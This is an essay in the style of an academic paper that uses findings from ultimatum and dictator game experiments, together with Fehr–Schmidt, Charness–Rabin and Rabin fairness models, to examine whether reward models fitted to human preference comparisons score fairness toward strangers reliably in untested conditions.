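# Bounded Self-Interest, Reciprocity and Whether Learned Reward Models Extend Fairness to Strangers

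## The games, the reward models and the argument to be tested

In behavioral economics, bounded self-interest refers to the finding that people give up money to treat others fairly and to punish those who treat them unfairly. A reward model is a machine-learning model, fitted to human comparisons, that gives any response or outcome a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train other models, including the language models behind chatbots.

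Research on fairness bears on reward models because reward models learn from human choices. Economists have spent more than forty years measuring how people treat strangers when real money is at stake. What people give or refuse depends on the other person's intentions, the options available, who is watching and who the other person is. A reward model learns from choices made under some of these conditions, then scores cases that arise under others. It is hard to discuss whether fairness toward strangers carries over without knowing how the experiments and the training work.

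### Nicer and more spiteful

Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler (1998), in *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics*, described three ways in which real people differ from the agent of standard economic theory: their reasoning, willpower and self-interest are all limited. Most people, they claim, care, or act as if they care, "about others, even strangers, in some circumstances". They disagree with standard theory about what goes into utility, the economist's measure of how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences, but not about whether people maximize it. They suggest that utility includes a person's own material payoff, the payoffs of some people the person knows well, the well-being of some strangers, the person's reputation, and the kind of person he or she wants to be.

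This differs from altruism in the ordinary sense. Jolls and colleagues use the example of farmers near Ithaca, New York, who leave vegetables on a roadside table next to a cash box. The farmers attach the box to the table, and its small slit lets money in but not out. Enough customers pay to make this worthwhile, even though they could take the corn for free. But people driving past a farm don't stop to put two dollars through the mail slot. They pay the farmer who has trusted them with the corn, which looks more like returning fair treatment than like a general wish to make farmers richer.

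People with bounded self-interest are kinder than a selfish person would be, but also more spiteful when someone treats them badly. A selfish person accepts a loss to hurt someone only if a later gain will make up for it, whereas real people do so without expecting any gain. Jolls and colleagues expect this behavior to matter mainly when one side has departed far from normal conduct. Economists have formally modeled both inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, and reciprocity, which means rewarding kind conduct and punishing unkind conduct.

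### Dividing ten dollars

Much of the evidence comes from two laboratory games. In their standard form, both use real money and pair people who stay anonymous to each other. The players don't have to protect a reputation or fear revenge, so they are strangers in a strict sense.

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum such as 10 dollars. The dictator decides how much to share with a second player, who must accept the split. A purely selfish dictator keeps all the money.

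The ultimatum game adds a veto. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide the $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept even one cent, because it is more than nothing. A purely selfish proposer would foresee this, offer one cent and keep $9.99.

Real players behave differently. Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first ultimatum experiment in 1982 with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Proposers offered 36.7 percent on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 percent on average, and responders rejected 16 percent of offers, leaving both players with nothing. The median sum at stake was 10 dollars, according to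 a working version of the paper (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003), so a typical offer was about four dollars.

Jolls and colleagues report that responders typically reject offers under 20 percent of the total. When experimenters ask responders for the smallest share they would accept, the average answer is between 20 and 30 percent. A responder who rejects $1.50 out of $10 gives up that money to keep a stranger from getting $8.50.

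*The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) combined data from repeated games and found that experienced responders reject low offers more often than beginners do, and accept high offers more often. Confusion should fade with practice, so this is evidence against an economist's first reaction, that the players are confused. Another objection is that the sums are too small to matter. *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies that varied the stakes and found almost no effect on ultimatum offers (0.02 standard deviations) and a small effect on dictator giving (0.15), with people giving a smaller share of larger sums. Responders are more sensitive to the amount. Oosterbeek and colleagues found fewer rejections when more money was at stake, and Jolls and colleagues concede that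 few people would refuse 5 percent of a million dollars.

The proposers' generosity is harder to interpret. Suppose responders accept a four-dollar offer as often as they accept offers in general, about 84 percent of the time. The proposer then expects to earn 0.84 × $6, or about $5.04. If responders reject an offer of $1.50 more than half the time, the proposer expects to earn less than 0.5 × $8.50, or $4.25. Even a completely selfish proposer who knew these rates would therefore prefer to offer four dollars. So Jolls and colleagues base their argument on the responders' behavior and say the proposers' offers are consistent with ordinary money-making.

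In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the offer. If fairness alone motivated proposers, they would give as much in this game as in the ultimatum game. Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the two in 1994 and found that ultimatum offers were significantly larger. In *Social preferences across different populations* (2021), Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a large scale, using a database of 96 ultimatum results and 144 dictator results. A conference draft of the paper gives average offers of 41.5 percent in the ultimatum game and 25.3 percent in the dictator game. With ten dollars to divide, those offers would be $4.15 and $2.53, so roughly $1.60 of the ultimatum offer looks like insurance against rejection, and the other $2.50 needs a different explanation.

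Estimates of dictator giving vary a little with the method. Adjusting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print some results more readily than others, raises the average in the conference draft to 30.6 percent. The best-known figure comes from Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, reports Engel's findings that the average dictator gives 28.3 percent and that 64 percent of dictators give something. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, reran Engel's analysis and found it robust, apart from its treatment of games in which the dictator may also take money from the other player. The average may describe few individual dictators, however. More than a third give nothing, so the others must give about 44 percent on average, which is not far from an equal split.

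### How developers make a reward model

A language model begins as a base model, which a developer trains to predict text. It can continue any text, but the result may not be helpful or decent. The most familiar way to fit the model to human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which starts with comparisons between responses.

A model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. Suppose a user is about to play the ultimatum game for 10 dollars and asks what to offer. One response recommends four dollars and the other recommends one cent. The rater picks the four-dollar response, and the developer records the choice along with tens of thousands of others about recipes, computer code, breakups and tax forms.

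The developer then fits a reward model to the records. Usually this is itself a language model, altered so that it puts out a single number, r, instead of text. What links the numbers to the choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers A, and exp is the exponential function. If the two scores are equal, P is one half. A one-point lead for A raises P to 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If nine raters in ten prefer the four-dollar advice, the best fit for that pair is a lead of ln 9, or about 2.2 points.

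The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 points to both responses leaves every probability the same, so a score of 5 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons either. Nine raters who think four dollars is the decent offer produce the same 2.2-point difference as nine who think it is the shrewd one.

What makes the reward model useful is that it also scores text that no rater ever saw. The developer can therefore use it to train the model that will talk to users, which engineers call the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, this could push the policy into strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026),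 in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the objective as the average reward minus (1/β) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Exactly one policy maximizes it:

π(y | x) = (1/Z) · π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

The probability that the trained policy π gives response y to prompt x is the base model's probability π₀, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets how much the reward counts. Real training only approximates this solution.

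Suppose the base model is equally likely to recommend four dollars or one cent, and A leads by the 2.2 points above. The trained policy favors A by nine to one when β is 1, just as the raters did, and by 729 to one when β is 3. At 729 to one, the policy almost always chooses A, even though one rater in ten rejected it. If the reward model mistakenly gives an answer a 2.2-point lead in a case that no rater saw, that lead will shape the policy just as strongly.

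Developers can also skip the separate reward model and directly raise the probability of preferred responses, though Christian and colleagues treat this as reward modeling too, with the reward left implicit. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers the reward people are pursuing from their actions, such as how much they give away in the dictator game, rather than from their judgments of paired responses. But the observer must make an assumption about how well people's actions serve their aims.

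### Strangers and unfamiliar cases

Dealing with new people and dealing with new situations are different problems for a reward model, but they are easy to confuse.

A stranger is someone the decider has no tie to and does not expect to deal with again. If a user asks how much to tip a waiter in a town she will never visit again, the waiter is a stranger to her. But people have written a great deal about tipping, and a reward model's training data may well include many questions like hers.

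An unfamiliar case is a situation unlike those in the data a model was trained on. For example, a user might ask how to share with his brother the income from an artificial copy of their late mother's voice. Although the brother is not a stranger, the situation has little precedent, and a rater may never have compared two answers to a similar question.

In some cases, the decider has no tie to the person affected and the training data may also contain nothing similar to the situation. For example, two software agents might divide a block of spare computing time between their owners, who have never met and will never learn how it was divided.

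A reward model's success with strangers is poor evidence that it will succeed in unfamiliar situations, and the reverse is also true. It could score tipping advice sensibly because its training data included so much of it, yet misjudge how to treat a stranger in an unusual setting. It could also handle unusual settings well in general but undervalue strangers in all of them. If a test changes the person and the situation at the same time, we can't tell which of these failures occurred.

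### The argument

The argument to be tested has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion.

1. Human fairness is conditional. How much people give, and what they refuse, changes with the circumstances.
2. Preference data sample few of those conditions.
3. A reward fitted to the data need not represent the conditions that the data leave out.
4. So its scores for strangers under untested conditions cannot be relied on without tests there.

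The first premise is that people differ, and that the same people would act differently if some feature of the situation changed, even when the amounts on offer stayed the same. Jolls and colleagues ran a small experiment that changed the source of the money. In an ordinary $10 ultimatum game, with the experimenter's money, responders demanded $1.94 on average. In another version, each student brought $5 to class, and each pair divided their combined $10. Standard theory predicts no change, because the $5 is a sunk cost. But average demands rose to between $3.21 and $3.73 in three groups of business and law students, and in each group between 23 and 40 percent of the students demanded their full $5 back.

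The selection rules in the conference draft of Cochard and colleagues support the same point. To get comparable averages, they excluded experiments in which players had earned their role, anonymity was incomplete, a charity received the money, or the instructions called the players "buyer" and "seller". They expected such details to change behavior. Their averages of 41.5 percent for ultimatum offers and 25.3 percent for dictator giving therefore describe behavior under a fairly narrow set of conditions.

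The second premise is that a large collection of chat transcripts contains few comparisons that isolate one feature of a situation, such as the source of the money. In principle, someone could check this by counting. A comparison between four dollars and one cent gives the reward model information about those two pieces of advice in that one situation. To learn that the source of the money matters, the model would need other comparisons in which the source differed and little else did. The same is true of intentions, observers and the relationship between the people. The transcripts might contain some of these comparisons by accident.

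The third premise is deliberately weak, because "need not represent" allows for luck and good guesses. One reward might favor generous offers, and another might favor offers that the other side will accept. Both would rank four dollars above one cent in the ultimatum game. In the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse, only the reward for generosity would still favor the larger gift. If a data set had plenty of advice about the ultimatum game but none about the dictator game, the developer could not tell from it which reward the model had learned.

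Part of what fills the gap comes from the base model. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They describe an earlier finding from scoring every possible one-word answer to a question about "the greatest thing ever". A reward model built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, with identical data and settings for both families, the difference in values persisted. This influence could help or harm strangers. Base models have learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness, so they may fill the gap well. But the two families fill it differently, and the preference data do not show which version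 is closer to what people would choose.

The fourth premise is only that nobody is yet entitled to rely on a reward model's scores for strangers under conditions that nobody has checked, although those scores might be good. This is narrower than claiming that reward models are unfair to strangers, and it doesn't apply to conditions under which someone has run the test and the model has passed.

The five-dollar experiment provides a human result for comparison. The test could use two versions of a prompt in which a responder asks whether to accept two dollars out of ten. In the first, the experimenter supplied all the money; in the second, the responder contributed five dollars of it. People are much less willing to accept when their own money is in the pot. If a reward model represents that condition, the lead of "accept" over "reject" should shrink or reverse in the second version. If the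 lead doesn't change, the model fails to capture a condition that raised the students' demands by more than a dollar.

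## Inequity aversion, and why the same choices fit several reward functions

Economists have a standard formula for inequity aversion. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), were looking for one principle behind some puzzling results. People exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when they bargain one to one, and they free-ride on a group's efforts but keep cooperating when the others can punish free riders. Fehr and Schmidt showed that the puzzles go away if some people care about equity. For two people, the utility function is

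U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here x is the person's own payoff and y is the other person's. Each "max" term equals the gap between them if the gap runs in that direction, and zero otherwise, so only one of the two terms ever applies. Alpha (α) is what it costs a person to be a dollar behind, and beta (β) is what it costs to be a dollar ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead, so α ≥ β, and that β is below 1. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the formula for training a policy.)

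### Two predictions for a pie of 1

Suppose a dictator divides a pie of size 1 and gives away a share s, up to one half. She keeps 1 − s and is ahead by 1 − 2s, so

U = (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Giving away a cent costs her a cent but narrows the gap by two cents. Giving therefore raises her utility only if β is above 0.5, and she then gives until the split is equal, because giving more would both lose her money and put her behind. If β is below 0.5, she keeps everything.

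Now take a responder in the ultimatum game who is offered a share s below one half. Accepting gives s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting gives zero. Rejecting is better when

s < α / (1 + 2α)

With α at 0.5 the threshold is 0.25, so this responder rejects anything under $2.50 out of $10. The threshold rises with α but never reaches one half. Responders who demand between 20 and 30 percent, the range of average demands in the ultimatum experiments, would have an α between one third and three quarters. The threshold doesn't depend on β, so we can't use rejections of low offers to infer how people behave when they are ahead.

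The formula's prediction for dictators is too stark. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, report that dictators' gifts cluster at zero and one half, which fits the formula. But many dictators give something in between, which the linear formula allows only if β is exactly 0.5. In Engel's meta-analysis, too, the dictators who gave anything averaged somewhat less than half.

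Making the formula nonlinear solves this. If guilt grows with the square of the gap, for example, the dictator maximizes (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s)², and her best gift is 1/2 − 1/(8β), or a quarter of the pie when β is 0.5. But many nonlinear formulas are possible, so we then have to infer the formula's shape from the choices, as well as the two parameters.

### Giving money to someone who is already ahead

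Charness and Rabin argued in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002) that, in the games that had inspired inequity aversion, people could reduce inequality at another player's expense only when that player had just given them a reason to retaliate. A dislike of inequality and a desire to retaliate therefore predicted the same choices.

They wrote a more general utility function. Leaving aside a term for how the other person has behaved, it is

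U = (1 − w)x + w · y

where the weight w on the other person's payoff is ρ (rho) when the decider is ahead and σ (sigma) when the decider is behind. Inequity aversion is the special case in which ρ = β and σ = −α. Charness and Rabin's alternative is that people care about the total payoff and about whoever has least. Concern for the total puts some positive weight on the other person's money in every case, and concern for the worst-off adds more when the other person is poorer. Both weights are then positive, with ρ the larger. So the two theories agree that people who are ahead will help, and they disagree about the sign of σ.

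To test this, Charness and Rabin ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. Seven were dictator games with two options, which rule out retaliation. The table lists these seven games with payoffs written as (own, other), and the last column shows who should choose option 2 under inequity aversion. One hundred units were worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and a dollar in Berkeley.

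| Option 1 | Option 2 | Chose option 2 | Who should choose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) | (400, 750) | 69% | nobody with α above 0 |
| (400, 400) | (375, 750) | 48% and 50% (two sessions) | nobody |
| (200, 800) | (0, 0) | 0% | anyone with α above 1/3 |
| (600, 300) | (500, 700) | 33% | nobody, if α ≥ β |
| (700, 200) | (600, 600) | 73% | anyone with β above 0.2 |
| (800, 0) | (400, 400) | 22% | anyone with β above 0.5 |

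The second row is the hardest for inequity aversion to explain. About half the deciders gave up 25 units so that someone else could have 350 more, although this left them far behind the other person. No α of zero or more produces that choice, but any σ above one fifteenth does. The sacrifice was small, at 25 cents or less.

The third row gives the decider the same choice as an ultimatum offer of 20 percent, except that no proposer made the offer. Fehr and Schmidt's 2006 survey puts the rejection rate for offers below 20 percent at 40 to 60 percent, yet none of the 36 deciders here chose (0, 0), which leaves both players with nothing. Charness and Rabin are cautious about treating this as strong evidence that a dislike of unequal payoffs doesn't drive rejections, because their participants were reluctant to reject in general. Even when another player had passed up an equal split to bring this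 choice about, only 9 to 12 percent chose (0, 0).

Inequity aversion better explains the first row, where 31 percent refused to let the other person get more even though it would have cost them nothing. It also fits the last two rows. Charness and Rabin's theory, concern for the total and the worst-off, was compatible with 97 percent of the 232 dictator choices, and inequity aversion with 75 percent. A theory can score well on this measure by allowing almost any choice, so it is more useful to look only at cases where a theory allowed just one of the two options. People chose that option 54 times out of 62 for Charness and Rabin's theory and 49 times out of 106 for inequity aversion.

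When Charness and Rabin fitted a single pair of weights to all the responders and deciders, ρ was 0.42 and σ was −0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. The average person helps those who have less and mostly ignores the payoffs of those who have more. But that average includes both people who pay to help someone richer and people who would block a richer person's gain. Charness and Rabin don't claim to have refuted Fehr and Schmidt, whose theory needs only about 40 percent of people to be inequity averse.

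### Two rewards that part ways

A utility function like these can also serve as a reward function, because it scores every outcome. Suppose a developer wants to learn a reward function from choices and has two candidates. One is inequity aversion with α = 0.5 and β = 0.6. The other is altruism that always puts a weight of 0.6 on the other person's payoff and 0.4 on the decider's own.

| Reward | (5, 5) | (8, 2) | (5, 9) |
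|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | 5 | 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 | 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 |
| Altruism | 5 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.4 |

The two rewards agree on (8, 2) because, when the decider is ahead, one of them is x − 0.6(x − y), which simplifies to the other, 0.4x + 0.6y. They therefore give identical scores to every outcome in which the decider has at least as much as the other person, and any number of comparisons between such outcomes would fit both equally well.

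The inequity-aversion and altruism rewards differ by 4.4 points on (5, 9). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of choosing (5, 9) over (5, 5) is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, with inequity aversion and 1/(1 + e^−2.4), or about 0.92, with altruism. When a stranger could gain without the user losing anything, the inequity-aversion reward leads to advice to block the gain, and the altruism reward to advice to welcome it.

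Here α is smaller than β, which violates Fehr and Schmidt's rule that α is at least as large as β, but raising α to 0.6 widens the disagreement. These are also not the only two candidates. In Charness and Rabin's model, the score of (5, 9) is 5 + 4σ, and data in which the decider is never behind do not limit σ. With Charness and Rabin's own estimate of σ, which is close to zero, the chance would be about one half.

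If the total stays fixed, even choices in which the decider is behind can't distinguish a dislike of gaps from a concern for the worst-off. The gap between two payoffs equals the total minus twice the smaller payoff. For (8, 2), the gap is 10 − 4 = 6. If every comparison divides the same ten dollars, a dislike of gaps with weight k therefore equals, apart from a constant, a concern for the worst-off with weight 2k. Concern for the total doesn't affect the choices. Varying the sum between prompts, say from $10 to $1,000, doesn't help, because a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, and both divide the same sum.

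This predicts that if the training comparisons never put the decider behind, or never vary the total, the learned reward will be undetermined in the missing cases. Its scores there will depend on something other than the raters' choices. Much ordinary advice about sharing never covers being behind, because a user with money to divide usually starts out ahead. A user who asks whether to recommend a colleague for a bonus bigger than her own would be behind if the colleague got it. A developer could count such cases to check whether the preference data contain enough of them.

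### What the theorems prove

Computer scientists call this problem partial identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data can fit more than one reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity remains with each common kind of data. It treats a data source as a function from rewards to observations. If two rewards produce the same observations, no learning algorithm can use those observations to choose between them. This is harmless if both rewards also lead to the same result in the intended use, a test that also appears in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A system that only advised people who were ahead could use either reward in the example.

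Their theorem about comparisons is rather encouraging. Suppose raters compare every possible stretch of behavior, down to single steps, as many times as anyone likes, and choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The comparisons then determine the reward of everything that can happen. In the example, showing people (5, 5) and (5, 9) often enough would distinguish the two reward functions, because about 12 percent would pick the second option under one and about 92 percent under the other. If raters compare only complete episodes from the start, their choices don't constrain the rewards of steps that no episode can reach. Their choices also leave some freedom to shift reward between earlier and later steps, but this doesn't change which policy is best.

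An outcome that raters never see is much like a step that no episode can reach. Skalse and colleagues note that if a system is used in situations very different from those in training, there are no guarantees, and the learned reward will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to settle on some solutions over others. For a reward model, that bias includes values inherited from its base model.

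Inverse reinforcement learning leaves the reward more ambiguous, because actions reveal less than comparisons of outcomes. Suppose people give strangers lottery tickets that win half the time, and an observer infers that giving a ticket is worth 3 points. This fits a reward of 6 for a winning ticket and 0 for a losing one, but it also fits a reward of 3 for either, if the giver cares only about the gesture. If the tickets start winning nine times in ten, the first reward function makes the gift worth 5.4 and the second still makes it worth 3. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, this type of data puts essentially no constraint on the learned reward for that action.

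Disagreement among raters is useful because it fixes the size of the difference in reward between two options. If everyone always prefers (5, 5) to (8, 2), that difference could be any positive number. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that with error-free raters, no number of comparisons is enough to recover the best policies in some tasks. It also covers tasks that can end early. If a developer trains a bargaining assistant on comparisons between single rounds, adding one point to the reward for every round leaves all the comparisons unchanged but makes longer negotiations earn more. These comparisons also carry no information about how heavily to discount later gains, which matters if one side is patient and the other isn't.

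All of these results assume that people choose as the learning algorithm expects, and Skalse and colleagues say this is unlikely to be exactly true. How much that matters is unclear. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), an adversary could construct small biases in behavior that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions that the paper defends as reasonable, the error grows only in proportion to the mistake about human behavior. The second result doesn't help when the data leave out some cases, since the two rewards in the example both fit raters who choose exactly as the algorithm assumes.

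### Varying the payoffs at random

In a standard dictator game, each dollar given, up to an equal split, both helps the recipient and narrows the gap between the players, so altruism and social comparison can both explain the gift. Varying the payoffs can separate these motives. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) used dictator games with two options and drew all four payoffs at random from the numbers 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games. In some of these games, the option that helps the recipient also widens the gap, so the two motives can favor different choices.

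The participants were 73 students who played for course credit and had eight seconds for each decision. They sometimes made their own choice and sometimes predicted another player's. Stanley and colleagues fitted 476 utility functions to the results. The best had separate weights for the person's own payoff, the other's payoff, envy at being behind and guilt at being ahead, plus exponents that make the response to larger amounts nonlinear. They measured fit with a score that penalizes extra parameters, and they treat a difference of 10 as decisive. Adding an altruism term improved the score by 433 points on average, and separating envy from guilt improved it by 355. These results favor a reward function with more terms than either of the two in the example.

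Even random payoffs don't settle what to call the parts, however. Take a selfish woman who values only her own payoff. Someone could also describe her as putting 0.7 on her own payoff and 0.3 on the other person's, while losing 0.3 for every point she is behind and gaining 0.3 for every point she is ahead. The sum is her own payoff in every case. With a linear formula, no choice could ever separate the selfish woman from this envious, gloating altruist, so Stanley and colleagues can separate them only through the exponents. I would therefore

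 be cautious about their finding that 51 percent of choosers had negative altruism, all the more because the paper's introduction puts the figure at about 27 percent.

Relabeling doesn't change the total weight on the other person's payoff, whether the chooser is ahead or behind. Ignoring the exponents, the average parameters in Stanley and colleagues' results put about 42 percent of the weight on the other person when the chooser is ahead and 4 percent when the chooser is behind. Charness and Rabin's estimates were 42 percent and roughly zero. The closeness of the match is probably partly chance, given the exponents and the different stakes. Still, both experiments suggest that people's concern for others drops sharply once they fall behind, and neither reward in the example includes that drop.

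### Spite and morality in the ultimatum game

A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 may have moral reasons, or may hate to see the other player do better. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, put both motives into one utility function. They add a moral concern to the Fehr–Schmidt terms, placing weight κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, on the payoff a person would get if the other player followed the same strategy. They analyze a version with β set to zero and prove that, for κ below 1, a person rejects some positive offers if and only if α is positive, which they call spite. Someone with moral concern and no spite makes generous offers but never rejects a positive offer.

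Morality still matters, because it amplifies spite. If utility is linear and the pie is 1, the rejection threshold is α/(1 − κ + 2α), provided the person's own offers are at least that high. With α at 0.5, increasing κ from 0 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 25 to 31 percent. But a person with no moral concern and an α of 0.83 has the same 31 percent threshold, so an observer who knows only the threshold can't tell how much of it comes from spite.

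Dictator games help tell these reward functions apart. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated the parameters of 96 people from an earlier experiment and sorted them into three types, two of which should reject some low offers. The first, 29 percent of the sample, has a β of 0.22, and its members should give away nearly 40 percent of the money as dictators. The second, 38 percent of the sample, has a β of −0.30, meaning its members enjoy being ahead, and they should give nothing. If the same parameters govern both rejecting and giving, a reward fitted only to rejections could belong to either type, and the two would lead to opposite advice for a user who holds all the money.

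These predictions come from fitted parameters, and the fit to ordinary ultimatum games is poor. The predicted threshold averages about 3 percent of the pie, against 33 percent in an experiment they use for comparison, and they present the exercise as qualitative. They also leave out reciprocity because they wanted to connect rejections to the dictator game, where it plays no part. The α in their model may therefore include anger at a particular proposer over a particular offer, which is a different motive from disliking anyone who has more.

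## Reciprocity as a response to intentions and past conduct

Anger at a proposer over a low offer is an example of reciprocity. Fehr and Schmidt explain in their 2006 survey that a reciprocal person's response depends on what she believes about the other person's reasons. An inequity-averse person cares about the gap between two payoffs whatever caused it, even a roll of the dice.

Reciprocity in this sense also differs from exchanges between people who expect to deal with each other again. A supplier who delivers on time to keep a customer, or who holds back a shipment to get prompt payment next month, can be entirely selfish. Economists call this weak reciprocity and reserve the term strong reciprocity for cases where nobody stands to gain later. Because people expect no further dealings with a stranger, only strong reciprocity can explain how they treat strangers. Some theorists think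 that players in one-shot experiments are misapplying habits that benefit them in repeated dealings. Fehr and Schmidt consider this partly right, because everyday norms of sharing clearly shape play in the laboratory.

An experiment in their survey separates anger from a dislike of unequal payoffs. Proposers chose between (5, 5) and (8, 2), where the first number is the proposer's payoff and the second the responder's. In the standard version, a rejection left both players with nothing, and 56 percent of responders rejected (8, 2). In the other version, a rejection took two from each player, turning (8, 2) into (6, 0). This left the gap between their payoffs at six, so an inequity-averse responder had no reason to pay for a rejection, but 19 percent of responders rejected the offer anyway.

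Fehr and Schmidt conclude that 19 of the 56 rejections, roughly a third, fit a pure taste for punishment. That share may be too low. In the standard game, a responder gives up two to reduce the proposer's payoff by eight, but in the altered game she gives up two to reduce it by only two. Some responders who wanted only to punish may have decided that the smaller reduction wasn't worth giving up two.

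### One offer, four alternatives

*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) compared four miniature ultimatum games. In each, the proposer could offer (8, 2), and a rejection gave both players nothing. The games differed in the proposer's alternative, which was an equal split of (5, 5), a reversed split of (2, 8), a greedier split of (10, 0), or no other offer.

According to Fehr and Schmidt's survey, 45 percent of responders rejected (8, 2) when the proposer could have chosen (5, 5) instead. The rejection rate was 27 percent when the alternative was (2, 8), 18 percent when the proposer had no choice, and 9 percent when the alternative was (10, 0).

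A reward that depends only on the final split cannot fit this pattern. Its scores for (8, 2) and (0, 0) are the same in all four games, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same rejection rate in each. If each game counts equally, the single rate with the smallest squared error is the average, about 25 percent.

| Other offer open to the proposer | Responders who rejected (8, 2) | Error of a 25% prediction |
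|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 45% | 20 points too low |
| (2, 8) | 27% | 2 points too low |
| None | 18% | 7 points too high |
| (10, 0) | 9% | 16 points too high |

The prediction misses by 11 points on average. Choosing a different number doesn't help much, because the highest and lowest rates are 36 points apart, so any single prediction must miss at least one of them by 18 or more. Changing α in the Fehr–Schmidt formula, or letting it vary from person to person, doesn't help either, because the payoffs never change. Falk and colleagues conclude more generally that economists should not define the utility of an action by its consequences alone, without regard to the alternatives.

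Consequences still matter. Nearly a fifth of responders rejected an offer that the proposer could not avoid making, and anger at the proposer's choice can't explain those rejections. The exact percentages may not hold in other games, since rejections were much rarer in Charness and Rabin's games, even after another player had passed up an equal split.

### Two ways to put kindness into a formula

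The economist Matthew Rabin proposed the first formal theory of reciprocity in 1993. As Fehr and Schmidt explain it, Rabin measures how kind one player is to another by comparing what she gives with what she could have given:

kindness = (amount given − fair amount) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The fair amount is halfway between the most and the least she could have given, leaving out any option that is worse for both players. If she has no choice, her kindness is zero.

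Suppose a proposer offers (8, 2) and expects the responder to accept. If the alternative was (5, 5), the fair amount is 3.5, and the proposer's kindness is (2 − 3.5)/3, or −0.5. If the alternative was (10, 0), the fair amount is 1 and the kindness is (2 − 1)/2, or +0.5. The same two dollars therefore count as unkind in the first game and kind in the second, which matches the rejection rates, highest in the first and lowest in the second. But the formula also gives −0.5 when the alternative was (2, 8), although responders rejected the offer much less often there. Rabin's fair amount ignores what the kinder offer would cost the proposer. Charness and Rabin describe a later theory, by Falk and Fischbacher, in which people mind a refusal to share equally more than a refusal to take the smaller share. That fits the drop in rejections from 45 percent when the alternative was (5, 5) to 27 percent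 when it was (2, 8).

In Rabin's theory, a player's utility is her own payoff plus a second term, the kindness she perceives in the other player multiplied by one plus her own kindness. When the other player is unkind, this product is negative, and she can shrink the loss by being unkind in return. Suppose a responder is offered (8, 2) when the proposer could have offered (5, 5). Her own kindness is 0 if she accepts, because accepting is the only option that isn't worse for both players, and −1 if she rejects.

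- Accepting gives 2 − 0.5 × (1 + 0) = 1.5.
- Rejecting gives 0 − 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0.

She accepts. But if we write the same payoffs in units of ten dollars, accepting gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and she rejects. Fehr and Schmidt object to this dependence on units, which arises because the theory adds an amount of money to a pure number. They also point out that when the stakes are small, each game has both a friendly and a hostile outcome, and which one occurs depends on what the players expect. So even if a learned reward of this type were exactly right, it might not determine how two strangers will treat each other.

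Charness and Rabin's own formula is simpler. If the other person has misbehaved, its reciprocity term lowers both weights on that person's payoff, ρ and σ, by an amount θ (theta). The weight σ applies when the responder is behind, so after misbehavior, accepting (8, 2) is worth 2 + 6(σ − θ) to her and rejecting is worth zero. If σ is zero, she rejects when θ is above one third.

Charness and Rabin define misbehavior as pursuing self-interest at the expense of the total payoff and the worst-off player. Passing up (5, 5) for (8, 2) seems to qualify, because it leaves the poorer player with less. Passing up (2, 8) doesn't, because the total and the smaller payoff stay the same. On this reading, the formula needs one rejection rate for the first game and another for the other three. Setting these at 45 and 18 percent leaves errors of 0, 9, 0 and 9 points, which reduces the average error from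 11 points to 4.5. A single yes-or-no fact about past conduct therefore removes more than half of the error. However, someone has to supply that fact, which is why Charness and Rabin call their term crude.

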